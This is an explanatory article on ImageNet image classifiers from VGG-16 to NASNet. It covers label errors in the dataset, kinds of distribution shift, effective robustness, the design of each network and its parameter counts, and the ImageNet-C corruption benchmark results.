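# Better ImageNet classifiers and unusual images: from VGG-16 to NASNet and after

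## What ImageNet measures and what counts as an unusual image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one name from a list fixed in advance. Nearly all leading classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network processes labelled pictures, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers so that the correct names score higher. The trained network uses a new picture's pixel values to compute a score for each name, and the name with the highest score is its first guess.

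Researchers have long compared classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. Across four well-known networks from 2014 to 2017 (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and NASNet), accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs rose from about 72% to about 83%. Those photographs look much like the ones the networks were trained on. Whether the gain extends to pictures that look different, such as a blurred snapshot, a pencil sketch or a chair lying on its back, depends a good deal on what one means by "different" and "extends".

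### The photographs and their labels

The full ImageNet database attaches pictures to the entries of WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 entries, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The commonly used benchmark is smaller, with 1,000 classes, none of which is a subtype of another. It comes from the annual competition that gave the paper its title, which began in 2010. The list of classes has not changed since 2012, when the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

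The training set has 1,281,167 images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The validation set has 50,000, exactly 50 per class. The test set has 100,000 images whose labels the organisers kept secret, and in principle final scores should come from it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that in practice most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation set. For ImageNet, the terms "validation set" and "test set" have become interchangeable. "Standard accuracy" means accuracy on the 50,000 validation images.

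The organisers collected candidate images by searching Flickr and other image search engines for the name of each class. They also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, then saw batches of these images with the definition of the class and marked the ones that contained it. Several workers voted on each image, and the organisers kept it only if a convincing majority had marked it. The number of votes needed varied by class, because people agree more readily on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat.

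The workers were asked only whether a picture contained a particular thing, such as a whippet, and not what else it showed. Each label is therefore a search term that the workers confirmed by vote. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) call the resulting choice of a single label often arbitrary. For example, a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, most of which are ImageNet classes too. Their team of seven trained annotators re-annotated the validation set, drawing a box around every object that stands out at first viewing. They judge about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

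That is hard to reconcile with the organisers' own check, in which Russakovsky and colleagues looked through 1,500 test images and found 5 errors. Some of the difference is probably due to how carefully each group looked. Most checkers would miss a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper", because the two snakes look nearly identical to anyone but a specialist. Volkov and colleagues settled that case by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Later estimates also differ. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists one earlier estimate of about 20% wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the 2026 relabelling with an older one, ReaL, and got error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. A tenth or somewhat more seems a fair estimate of the error rate,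 though not a precise one.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first guess is the labelled class. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the labelled class is among the five highest-scoring guesses. Top-5 is useful because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. A classifier cannot tell which of the two was labelled, but with five guesses it can list both. From 2012 the competition used only top-5, after the organisers had found that it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 and a third measure, which penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two kinds of dog.

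Outside the competition, top-1 accuracy became the preferred measure, and papers still report it most often. "Accuracy" without qualification means top-1 accuracy. A classifier that answers "apple" to the strawberry picture gets no credit for that image. Random guessing would score 0.1% on top-1, so 72% was already far above chance.

### Five ways for a picture to be unusual

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested on. The "distribution" is the imagined source of the pictures, with its typical subjects, angles and lighting. Nobody can specify that source exactly, so there is no clear border between usual and unusual images. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, calls any such border arbitrary. He adds that distance from the training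 images is a poor guide to difficulty, because two photographs of one object from different sides may share hardly any pixel values and still be easy to recognise.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) divide shifts into natural and synthetic ones. A shift is natural if the test set consists of unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Four of the five kinds below are natural.

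The mildest shift is **a new sample of ordinary photographs**, such as another amateur snapshot of a pier from Flickr, no stranger than the piers already in ImageNet. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took uploads from a similar period and showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 candidates for a class. Following ImageNet's instructions, they asked workers to select images of the object even if the scene was cluttered or something partly hid the object, and to avoid drawings and paintings. If they had reproduced the procedure perfectly, there would be no shift, and any drop in accuracy beyond chance would mean that researchers had tuned their models to the old 50,000 images.

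**Corrupted images** are synthetic. A tester might take a validation photograph of a phone and add grainy noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy JPEG compression. Because the original photograph is available for comparison, the tester knows exactly what changed, which isn't possible with new photographs. The drawback is that filters only imitate real conditions such as snow. Adversarial examples also belong in this category. To make one, an algorithm searches for a change to an image that people barely see but that flips the classifier's answer.

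Because the instructions to workers banned drawings, **renditions** are a distribution shift. A charcoal sketch of a whippet keeps the outline but loses the colour, fur and background. ImageNet-R collects paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch collects sketches for all 1,000. Some renditions got into the original ImageNet anyway, and Volkov and colleagues had to introduce a special mark for them after their annotators kept asking whether to label a toy gun as a toy or a gun.

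Images with **odd poses and backgrounds** are also real photographs of real objects, but people would not normally take or upload them. An example is a photo of a kitchen chair upside down on a bed. Search engines return few such images. The test set ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

The last kind of unusual image is selected because **a particular model failed on it**. These images may have nothing visible in common. A plain, well-lit photograph of a mushroom qualifies if the model labelled it as something else. ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong, drawn from a large number of labelled images downloaded from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. This method is called adversarial filtering. One side effect is that ResNet-50 fails such a set by construction, so its score there doesn't measure how hard the images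 are in general.

The other side effect is that a filter that keeps a classifier's failures also keeps mislabelled pictures, because a correct answer counts as wrong when the label is wrong. In Guo's formula, the share of wrong labels in the finished test set is π × c / f, where π is the share of the original pool that is mislabelled, c is the share of those mislabelled images that the filter keeps, and f is the share of the whole pool that it keeps. Suppose a pool of 1,000 images contains 100 wrong labels, and the filter keeps 80 of those but only 180 of the 900 correctly labelled images. The share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 31%, or 80 out of 260. The remedy is to have people check the remaining images, and annotators for ImageNet-A did select clear pictures of single objects after the filtering.

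Human checking matters for all five kinds, since a drop in accuracy only counts against a classifier if the task is still doable. Taori and colleagues therefore restrict their natural shifts to test sets that people have reviewed thoroughly, arguing that an ideal classifier would show no substantial drop on them. They also compare accuracy over the same classes, so if the unusual images cover only 200 classes, they measure standard accuracy on validation images of those 200.

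### Pictures of things the model never learned

All of these tests keep the list of classes fixed. A picture of a phone may be foggy, sketched or upside down, but the right answer is still "phone". Other research tests classifiers on objects outside their list, where the right answer is to decline to give a label. Spratling illustrates the difference with a classifier that has learned phones and radios. It fails the first kind of test if it labels an altered picture of a phone "radio", and the second if it labels another kind of object "phone".

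The two problems are easy to confuse because researchers call both "out-of-distribution". In the first, only the look of the images changes, while in the second the set of possible answers changes too. Tests of rejection, the second problem, usually record only whether the model accepted or refused each image, not whether it named the object correctly. A model that perfectly separated known from unknown objects but named the known ones at random could therefore get a perfect score. The two problems can also call for different responses to the same image. A classifier should call a phone with a smashed screen a phone, while a system that looks for defects should flag it. The question of whether gains on ImageNet carry over concerns only the first problem.

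### Three things "moving together" can mean

In the weakest sense, gains on the validation set and on unusual images go together if a newer network classifies more images correctly than an older one on both. That may be all that matters to someone who just wants to use the better network.

One could also ask whether the accuracy gap shrinks. The gap is standard accuracy minus accuracy on the unusual images, in percentage points. Taori and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show that a model can do better by the first reading but worse by this one. One model scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift while the first model's drops by 5, so they would call the first model more robust.

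The third reading is the most demanding and needs information beyond a model's standard accuracy and its accuracy on unusual images. Among ordinary models, those not designed or specially trained for robustness, the two accuracies tend to be regularly related. This relation makes it possible to predict a model's accuracy on the unusual images from its standard accuracy alone. Effective robustness is the amount by which the model's actual accuracy on those images exceeds the prediction.

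A hypothetical example shows how the three answers can differ. Suppose ordinary models with 70% standard accuracy get 50% on some shifted set, and those with 80% get 64%.

| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy gap | Prediction from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 50% |
| Newer model | 80% | 62% | 18 points | 64% |

Accuracy on the shifted set rose by 12 points and the gap shrank by 2, so the answers to the first two questions are yes. The answer to the third is no, because an ordinary model with the newer model's accuracy on the standard test set would have reached 64% on the shifted set. Only the first answer would be yes if the newer model had scored 58% there, and all three would be yes if it had scored 66%.

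### The log-odds scale

The third reading depends entirely on the prediction, which is easiest to make if the models lie on a straight line. A straight line works poorly near the ends of a plain percentage scale, because accuracy cannot pass 100% and the last few points are the hardest to gain. A five-point gain from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while the same gain from 90% to 95% removes half of them.

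The log-odds scale corrects for this. It takes the natural logarithm of the odds, the number of right answers per wrong one, so accuracy p becomes ln(p/(1−p)). At 50% there is one right answer per wrong one, which gives 0. At 75% there are three, which gives 1.10, and at 90% there are nine, which gives 2.20. A rise from 75% to 90% is therefore as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 75%. Taori and colleagues chose the scale mainly because it gave the best straight-line fits in practice.

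Recht and colleagues use the similar probit scale, which replaces the logarithm of the odds with the inverse of Φ, the bell curve's cumulative function. They also offer a simple model of why a straight line might appear. In this model, each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). On the probit scale, this becomes (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which rises in a straight line with skill. A harder test set has a different μ and σ, but they are the same for every classifier, so plotting the scores on one set against the scores on another also gives a straight line. Recht and colleagues say that the model illustrates how the pattern could arise and should not be taken as the true explanation.

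The log-odds scale also shows why a shrinking gap is weak evidence of robustness. If a shift lowers every ordinary model's accuracy by half a unit of log-odds, a model with 75% standard accuracy drops to about 64.5%, and one with 90% drops to about 84.5%. The gap is roughly half as large for the second model, 5.5 points instead of 10.5, though neither model beats the trend. A model with 10% standard accuracy would lose less than 4 points, the smallest gap of the three.

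## From VGG-16 to NASNet, 2014–2017

VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and NASNet are all convolutional networks that differ mainly in how they arrange their convolutions. They make a good running example because trained copies of all four are public, so researchers could later run the same networks on a series of new test sets.

### How a convolution works

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a filter, a small grid of adjustable numbers called weights, across the picture. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The sum is 0 over a plain wall, because the products cancel, and large where a dark door meets a white wall to its right, so this filter detects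 vertical edges. Useful filters emerge during training, without anyone setting the weights by hand.

A layer has many filters, and each produces its own grid of sums, called a channel. Each filter in the next layer covers all of these channels, so a 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Between layers, the network replaces negative sums with zero, a step known as ReLU. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution. At a few points, the network halves the height and width of the grid, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 square (max-pooling). Values deep in the network therefore depend on large areas of the photograph, and the last layer turns them into 1,000 class scores.

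Two common measures of a network's size are the number of parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and the number of multiply-adds, which are the multiplications needed to classify one image. The two counts can be very different because a convolution reuses each of its weights at every position in the grid.

### VGG-16

VGG-16 is named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, where Simonyan and Zisserman developed it. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) studies how depth affects accuracy by comparing networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 weight layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. The first layers have 64 channels, and the number doubles after each pooling step until it reaches 512.

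Earlier competition entries began with large filters, 11×11 pixels in the 2012 winner. VGG-16 uses 3×3 filters everywhere. Two stacked 3×3 layers cover a 5×5 area, because each value in the second layer depends on a 3×3 patch of the first layer's output, and the outer values in that patch each depend on pixels one step beyond it. With C channels going into and out of each layer, the two layers have 2 × 9 × C² = 18C² weights, 28% fewer than the 25C² in a single 5×5 layer, and they allow an extra ReLU between them. Three 3×3 layers cover the same area as one 7×7 layer, with 27C² weights instead of 49C².

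Simonyan and Zisserman tested the idea by replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in their 13-layer network with one 5×5 layer. The top-1 error was 7% higher, presumably in percentage points. The modified network was shallower and had larger filters, so the test supports the combination of depth and small filters rather than either one alone.

VGG-16 is huge despite its small filters, and counting its parameters by hand shows why. A 3×3 convolutional layer has 9 × (input channels) × (output channels) weights, plus one constant, called a bias, per output channel. The first layer goes from 3 colour channels to 64, so it has 9 × 3 × 64 + 64 = 1,792 parameters. The second goes from 64 to 64 and has 36,928. All 13 convolutional layers together have 14,714,688.

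By then, five pooling steps have reduced the 224×224 grid to 7×7, with 512 channels, or 25,088 numbers in all. The first fully connected layer links each of them to 4,096 outputs, which takes 25,088 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 102,764,544 parameters. The last two layers add 16,781,312 and 4,097,000. The whole network has 138,357,544 parameters, consistent with the 138 million that Simonyan and Zisserman report.

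Three quarters of the parameters are therefore in one layer, which does very little of the computation because it uses each weight only once per image. The second convolutional layer uses its 36,864 weights at all 50,176 positions of the full-size grid, so it needs about 18 times as many multiplications. A parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a network does, and later designs removed most of VGG-16's parameters without losing accuracy.

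Depth helped up to a point. When Simonyan and Zisserman trained and tested at one image scale, the top-1 error fell from 29.6% with 11 layers to 28.7% with 13 and 27.0% with 16, but was 27.3% with 19.

### ResNet-50

A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft Research found that extra layers could make a network less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, they trained two plain networks in the style of VGG. The top-1 error was 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also made more errors on the training images throughout training, so the result can't be explained by overfitting, where a large network fits the quirks of its training images and then does badly on new ones.

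This is odd, because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one. If 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged were added to the trained 18-layer network, the resulting 34-layer network would have exactly the same error. So a solution at least this good exists, but training did not find it. He and colleagues argue that the usual explanation, a training signal that fades on its way back through many layers, is unlikely, because they checked that the signal did not fade. Training for three times as long did not help. They suspected that very deep plain networks improve extremely slowly during training, and left the cause to future work.

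Their remedy was to make "pass the input on unchanged" easy to learn. A residual block computes

y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F(x) is the output of the two or three layers inside it. A shortcut carries x around those layers and adds it back at the end. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. In a plain network, the same layers would need finely tuned weights to reproduce their own input.

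Adding shortcuts cut the 34-layer network's error from 28.54% to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed, at 27.88%. The shortcuts in this test had no parameters, and the layout and training were otherwise the same, so the 3.5-point drop came from a single design change. This is about the cleanest evidence on architecture in any of the four papers.

The reason residual networks work is less certain than the result. Kaiming He and colleagues found some support for their explanation on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The layers of residual networks generally had smaller outputs than those of plain networks, as one would expect if most blocks change their input only slightly.

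ResNet-50 also used a block that needed less computation, because 50 layers of full-width 3×3 convolutions would have taken too long to train. This "bottleneck" block has three layers. The first is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately and reduces them from 256 to 64. The second is a 3×3 convolution on those 64 channels, and the third is another 1×1 convolution, which restores the 256. The block has 16,384 + 36,864 + 16,384 = 69,632 weights. Two 3×3 layers on the full 256 channels would have 1,179,648, about 17 times as many.

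The network's 50 layers consist of sixteen bottleneck blocks of three layers each, plus one layer at the start and one at the end. Just before the last layer, the network averages each of its 2,048 channels over the whole grid, so it has no layer like VGG-16's with 103 million parameters. The layers have about 25.5 million parameters in total, less than a fifth as many as VGG-16. He and colleagues put the computation at 3.8 billion multiply-adds, compared with 15.3 billion for VGG-16.

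### Inception-v3

GoogLeNet, the first of the Inception networks, won the 2014 competition with a top-5 error of 6.7%, ahead of VGG's 7.3%. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced the network, reports that it has a twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner. GoogLeNet consists largely of "Inception modules", in which several branches process the same input in parallel. One branch might use 1×1 filters, another 3×3 and another 5×5. The module stacks their outputs as separate channels, so the designer doesn't have to pick one filter size for each layer.

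Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, looked for ways to reduce the computation in Inception modules so that they could build a larger network. They replaced each 5×5 convolution with two 3×3 ones, which gave the same 28% reduction as in VGG. Because the two layers were meant only to imitate one larger filter, they also tested whether the ReLU between them mattered. In one experiment, a network with the ReLU reached 77.2% top-1 accuracy, and one without it reached 76.2%.

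They then split filters into strips. A 3×1 convolution followed by a 1×3 convolution covers the same area as a 3×3 convolution, but uses 6 weights instead of 9 for each pair of channels. Splitting a 7×7 filter this way reduces 49 weights to 14. This worked badly in the early layers but very well on grids about 12 to 20 positions across. Inception-v3 uses the 7×7 version where its grid is 17×17.

Two of the other changes concern training only. One is **label smoothing**. Normally, training pushes the network to give the labelled class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. It can never quite get there, because the scores behind those probabilities would have to be infinitely far apart, so training keeps driving them apart and the network becomes overconfident. Label smoothing replaces the target for class k with

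q′(k) = (1 − ε)·δ(k, y) + ε/K

where y is the labelled class, δ(k, y) is 1 for that class and 0 for the rest, and K is the number of classes. With ε = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the target is 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The best possible gap between their scores is now finite, ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1.

The other is a change to the auxiliary classifier, a small second classifier attached partway through the network, whose errors also count during training. GoogLeNet's designers had added such classifiers to help the training signal reach the early layers. Szegedy and colleagues found that their auxiliary classifier made no difference early in training and gave a slight gain near the end. They concluded that it works as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting.

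Their results after each change show roughly how much of the gain came from the layout and how much from training. The base network had a top-1 error of 23.4%. A different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, brought it to 23.1%, and label smoothing to 22.8%. Splitting the 7×7 convolution in the first layer into three 3×3 ones brought it to 21.6% but added a billion operations per image. Normalising the values inside the auxiliary classifier brought it to the final 21.2%. Of the 2.2 points gained, 1.2 came from the layout and 1.0 from changes that matter only during training. These shares might be different if they had made the changes in another order, but training clearly accounts for a good part of the gain.

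### NASNet

People designed the first three networks by hand. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) used an automatic search to design part of NASNet in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. Searching on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so they searched for a small building block, called a cell, on CIFAR-10 and then used many copies of it for ImageNet.

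A cell consists of five blocks, and each block requires five decisions. Two select the block's inputs, either from the two preceding cells or from blocks already in the cell. Two more select an operation for each input from a list of 13 that includes a 3×3 convolution, a pooling step and no change. The fifth is whether to add the two results or stack them as separate channels. The search covers two kinds of cell, a "normal" one that keeps the size of the grid and a "reduction" one that halves its height and width, so a complete design is a sequence of 50 decisions.

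A second neural network, the controller, generates these sequences. At each step it assigns probabilities to the options, and the search program uses them to draw one option at random. The program then builds a small network from the resulting cells, trains it on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the training images, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses this accuracy to adjust the controller, so that decisions that led to accurate networks become more likely. The search stopped after 20,000 networks. Zoph and colleagues then trained the best 250 fully and named the most accurate one NASNet-A.

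The NASNet search took four days on 500 GPUs. A footnote in the paper gives the total as 2,000 GPU-hours, which must be a slip for GPU-days. *SNAS* (2018), a later paper on architecture search, lists 1,800 GPU-days, which fits the NASNet paper's appendix, where 450 networks were training at any one time.

The controller was only partly responsible for NASNet's success. Zoph and colleagues also ran the search with purely random decisions, and the controller's best network beat the best random one by a little over 1% on CIFAR-10. The random designs were already good because people had done much of the design work in advance. Zoph and colleagues had picked the 13 operations because they were common in successful networks, and had fixed the overall plan of repeated cells by hand.

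For ImageNet, they kept the layout of the two cells from CIFAR-10, stacked more copies of them, and trained the whole network from scratch. The number of cells and channels is adjustable, so the same cell design yields networks of very different sizes. In comparisons, "NASNet" usually means the largest version, NASNet-A Large.

### Sizes and scores

Recht and colleagues measured the accuracies below on the validation set with publicly available weights. The sizes of Inception-v3 and NASNet come from Zoph and colleagues. Szegedy and colleagues give a lower figure for Inception-v3's computation, 4.8 billion operations.

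| Network | Date of paper | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Input size (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | September 2014 | 138 million | 15.3 billion | 224×224 | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50 | December 2015 | 25.5 million | 3.8 billion | 224×224 | 76.1% |
| Inception-v3 | December 2015 | 23.8 million | 5.7 billion | 299×299 | 77.3% |
| NASNet-A Large | July 2017 | 88.9 million | 23.8 billion | 331×331 | 82.5% |

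The rows are ordered by accuracy, not strictly by date. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 appeared in the same month, and neither was built on the other. The two middle networks are more accurate than VGG-16 with a fraction of its parameters and computation, so accuracy does not simply increase with size.

Accuracy rose by 10.9 points from the first row to the last, and the ratio of right to wrong answers rose from about 2.5 to 4.7. On the log-odds scale, slightly more than half of that rise came in the last step, from Inception-v3 to NASNet. As of 2026, the ImageNet record is above 90%, set by much larger networks trained on far more images than the ImageNet training set contains. Perhaps a tenth of the validation labels are wrong, so small gains at that level are hard to interpret.

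The papers report higher numbers than this table, mainly because they used different test methods. A network with a fixed input size takes a square cut from the photograph, called a crop. The simplest test uses one crop from the centre. Averaging the network's results over several crops, or over the same picture at several sizes, usually raises accuracy but takes several times as much computation.

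| Network | Public weights | Simplest test in the paper | Most elaborate test of a single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 73.0% (one image size) | 75.6% (three sizes, many crops) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.2% (10 crops) | 79.3% (five sizes) |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 78.8% (one crop) | 81.2% (144 crops) |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 82.7% | none given |

Comparing figures from different papers can therefore reverse the models' ranking. ResNet-50 tested at five image sizes (79.3%) scores higher than Inception-v3 tested with one crop (78.8%), but it scores lower when both are compared on the simple test. Ensembles also make comparison harder. Szegedy and colleagues averaged the outputs of four Inception-v3 networks over 144 crops and got about 82.8%, matching what a single NASNet achieved a year and a half later.

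Some of the differences are smaller and easier to miss. Szegedy and colleagues left out 1,762 validation images that the competition's organisers had blacklisted. Their top-1 error was about 0.2 points higher on all 50,000 images. Public copies of the same network can also score differently. Recht and colleagues tested versions from two software libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Inception-v3 scored 77.3% in PyTorch and 78.0% in TensorFlow, while VGG-16 scored 71.6% and 70.9%. The gap between ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 in the main table is only 1.2 points, not much larger than the 0.7-point gap between the two copies of either network.

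### What changed besides the architecture

The training recipe and the size of the input images changed along with the architectures, so better architectures may not account for all of the rise in accuracy from 71.6% to 82.5%.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | NASNet-A Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input size (pixels) | 224 | 224 | 299 | 331 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | SGD with momentum | RMSProp | RMSProp |
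| Batch normalisation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dropout | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Label smoothing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Auxiliary classifier | no | no | yes | yes |

SGD with momentum adjusts the weights in small steps and carries over part of the previous step. RMSProp also scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its corrections. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's values at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one value. NASNet's recipe also includes ScheduledDropPath, which switches off whole paths within a cell, more often as training goes on.

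Batch normalisation, introduced after VGG-16, shifts and rescales the values in each channel so that they have a similar average and spread across a batch of training images. In tests by Recht and colleagues, a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation scored 73.4%, 1.8 points more than the original. That gain is two fifths of the gap between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, achieved without shortcut connections. Whether batch normalisation counts as architecture or training recipe is partly a matter of taste, because it is part of the finished network but mainly serves to make training easier.

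Larger images also require more computation. A 331×331 image has 2.2 times as many pixels as a 224×224 one, so the same convolutions need about 2.2 times as many multiplications. Szegedy and colleagues tried to separate the effects of image size and computation by adjusting the first layers so that networks with different input sizes needed nearly the same amount of computation. Accuracy was 75.2% with 79-pixel images, 76.4% with 151 pixels and 76.6% with 299. This suggests that the extra detail in a larger image adds little by itself, at least above about 150 pixels, and that most of the benefit comes from the extra computation. However, they tested only one family of networks and no images as large as NASNet's 331 pixels.

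Zoph and colleagues provide a fairer comparison of Inception-v3 and NASNet than the headline numbers. They built a medium-sized NASNet with 22.6 million parameters, 4.9 billion multiply-adds and 299-pixel images, all very close to Inception-v3. They also trained it in almost the same way, apart from a new regulariser, ScheduledDropPath. It reached 80.8%, against the 78.8% published for Inception-v3. The large NASNet, with nearly five times the computation and 331-pixel images, reached 82.7%. So of the 3.9 points between Inception-v3 and the large NASNet, about 2 came with the new cell (and perhaps the regulariser), and the other 1.9 came from using a larger network and larger images.

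No such comparison is available for all the models from VGG-16 to NASNet, and the public weights reflect all of these differences. Later retraining of ResNet-50 with newer recipes raised its accuracy considerably without changing its architecture, so its rank among these models never depended on architecture alone.

A training recipe that hardly changes standard accuracy can still affect how well a network does on other tasks. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) took ImageNet networks and retrained only the last layer for each of 12 other image collections, including flowers, cars and types of food. With publicly available weights, they found no significant correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on the new tasks. When they retrained 16 networks with uniform settings, without label smoothing, dropout or auxiliary classifiers,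 the correlation was 0.99.

Changing these settings moved ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. On the new tasks, switching from the usual Inception settings to the best ones made about as much difference as switching from the worst of the 16 networks to the best. The effect was much weaker when training adjusted the whole network instead of only the last layer. Because these tasks had new labels, they don't measure how well a finished ImageNet classifier handles unusual pictures. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with the public versions of the four networks, since a training choice that barely changes validation accuracy can matter a great deal elsewhere.

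## Tests with altered images, 2017–2019

The easiest way to get unusual pictures is to alter ordinary ones. The labels stay valid as long as people can still recognise the objects, and every network can be tested on the same changes. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which blur and noise hurt the networks much more than compression or changes in contrast. With strong noise, average accuracy fell below 20% on pictures that people still recognised easily. Dodge and Karam then compared networks with people directly in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017). People coped better with noise and blur, even after the networks had extra training on such distortions.

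Each of these studies used its own distortions, so scores from different papers could hardly be compared. A common test set became available in 2019.

### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. Three are kinds of noise, such as the grain of a photo taken in poor light. Four are kinds of blur: defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass. The weather group includes snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital group includes contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and an elastic distortion that stretches or squeezes small regions. Each type has five levels of severity, from slight to extreme, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set.

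Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because researchers would then overestimate how well a network copes with damaged images in general. They supply four extra types of corruption for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough. Let E(c) be a network's top-1 error on corruption c, averaged over the five severities, and A(c) the same figure for AlexNet. The corruption error is

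CE(c) = 100 × E(c) / A(c)

and its average over the 15 types is the **mean corruption error**, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can lower its mCE simply by making fewer mistakes on all images, altered or not. The second measure therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds. With E₀ and A₀ for the errors on unaltered images, it is

Relative CE(c) = 100 × (E(c) − E₀) / (A(c) − A₀)

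and its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. For each corruption, this is the network's accuracy gap as a percentage of AlexNet's.

For example, AlexNet gets 43.5% of the unaltered images and 81.9% of the foggy ones wrong, while ResNet-50 gets 23.9% and about 54% wrong. ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is therefore 54/82, or 66%. Fog adds about 30 points to its error rate and 38 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 79%. With JPEG compression, ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet on corruption error (77%) but worse on relative corruption error (132%). It makes fewer errors on the compressed images (47% against 61%), but compression adds 23 points to its error rate and only 17 to AlexNet's.

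### From AlexNet to ResNet and beyond

The last three rows below are for newer designs. In a DenseNet, each layer in a block passes its output to all later layers in that block. A ResNeXt is a ResNet with many parallel branches in each block.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
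| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, while the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better accuracy explains most of the progress, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed". By their figures, corruption adds an average of about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 37 to ResNet-50's across the 15 types.

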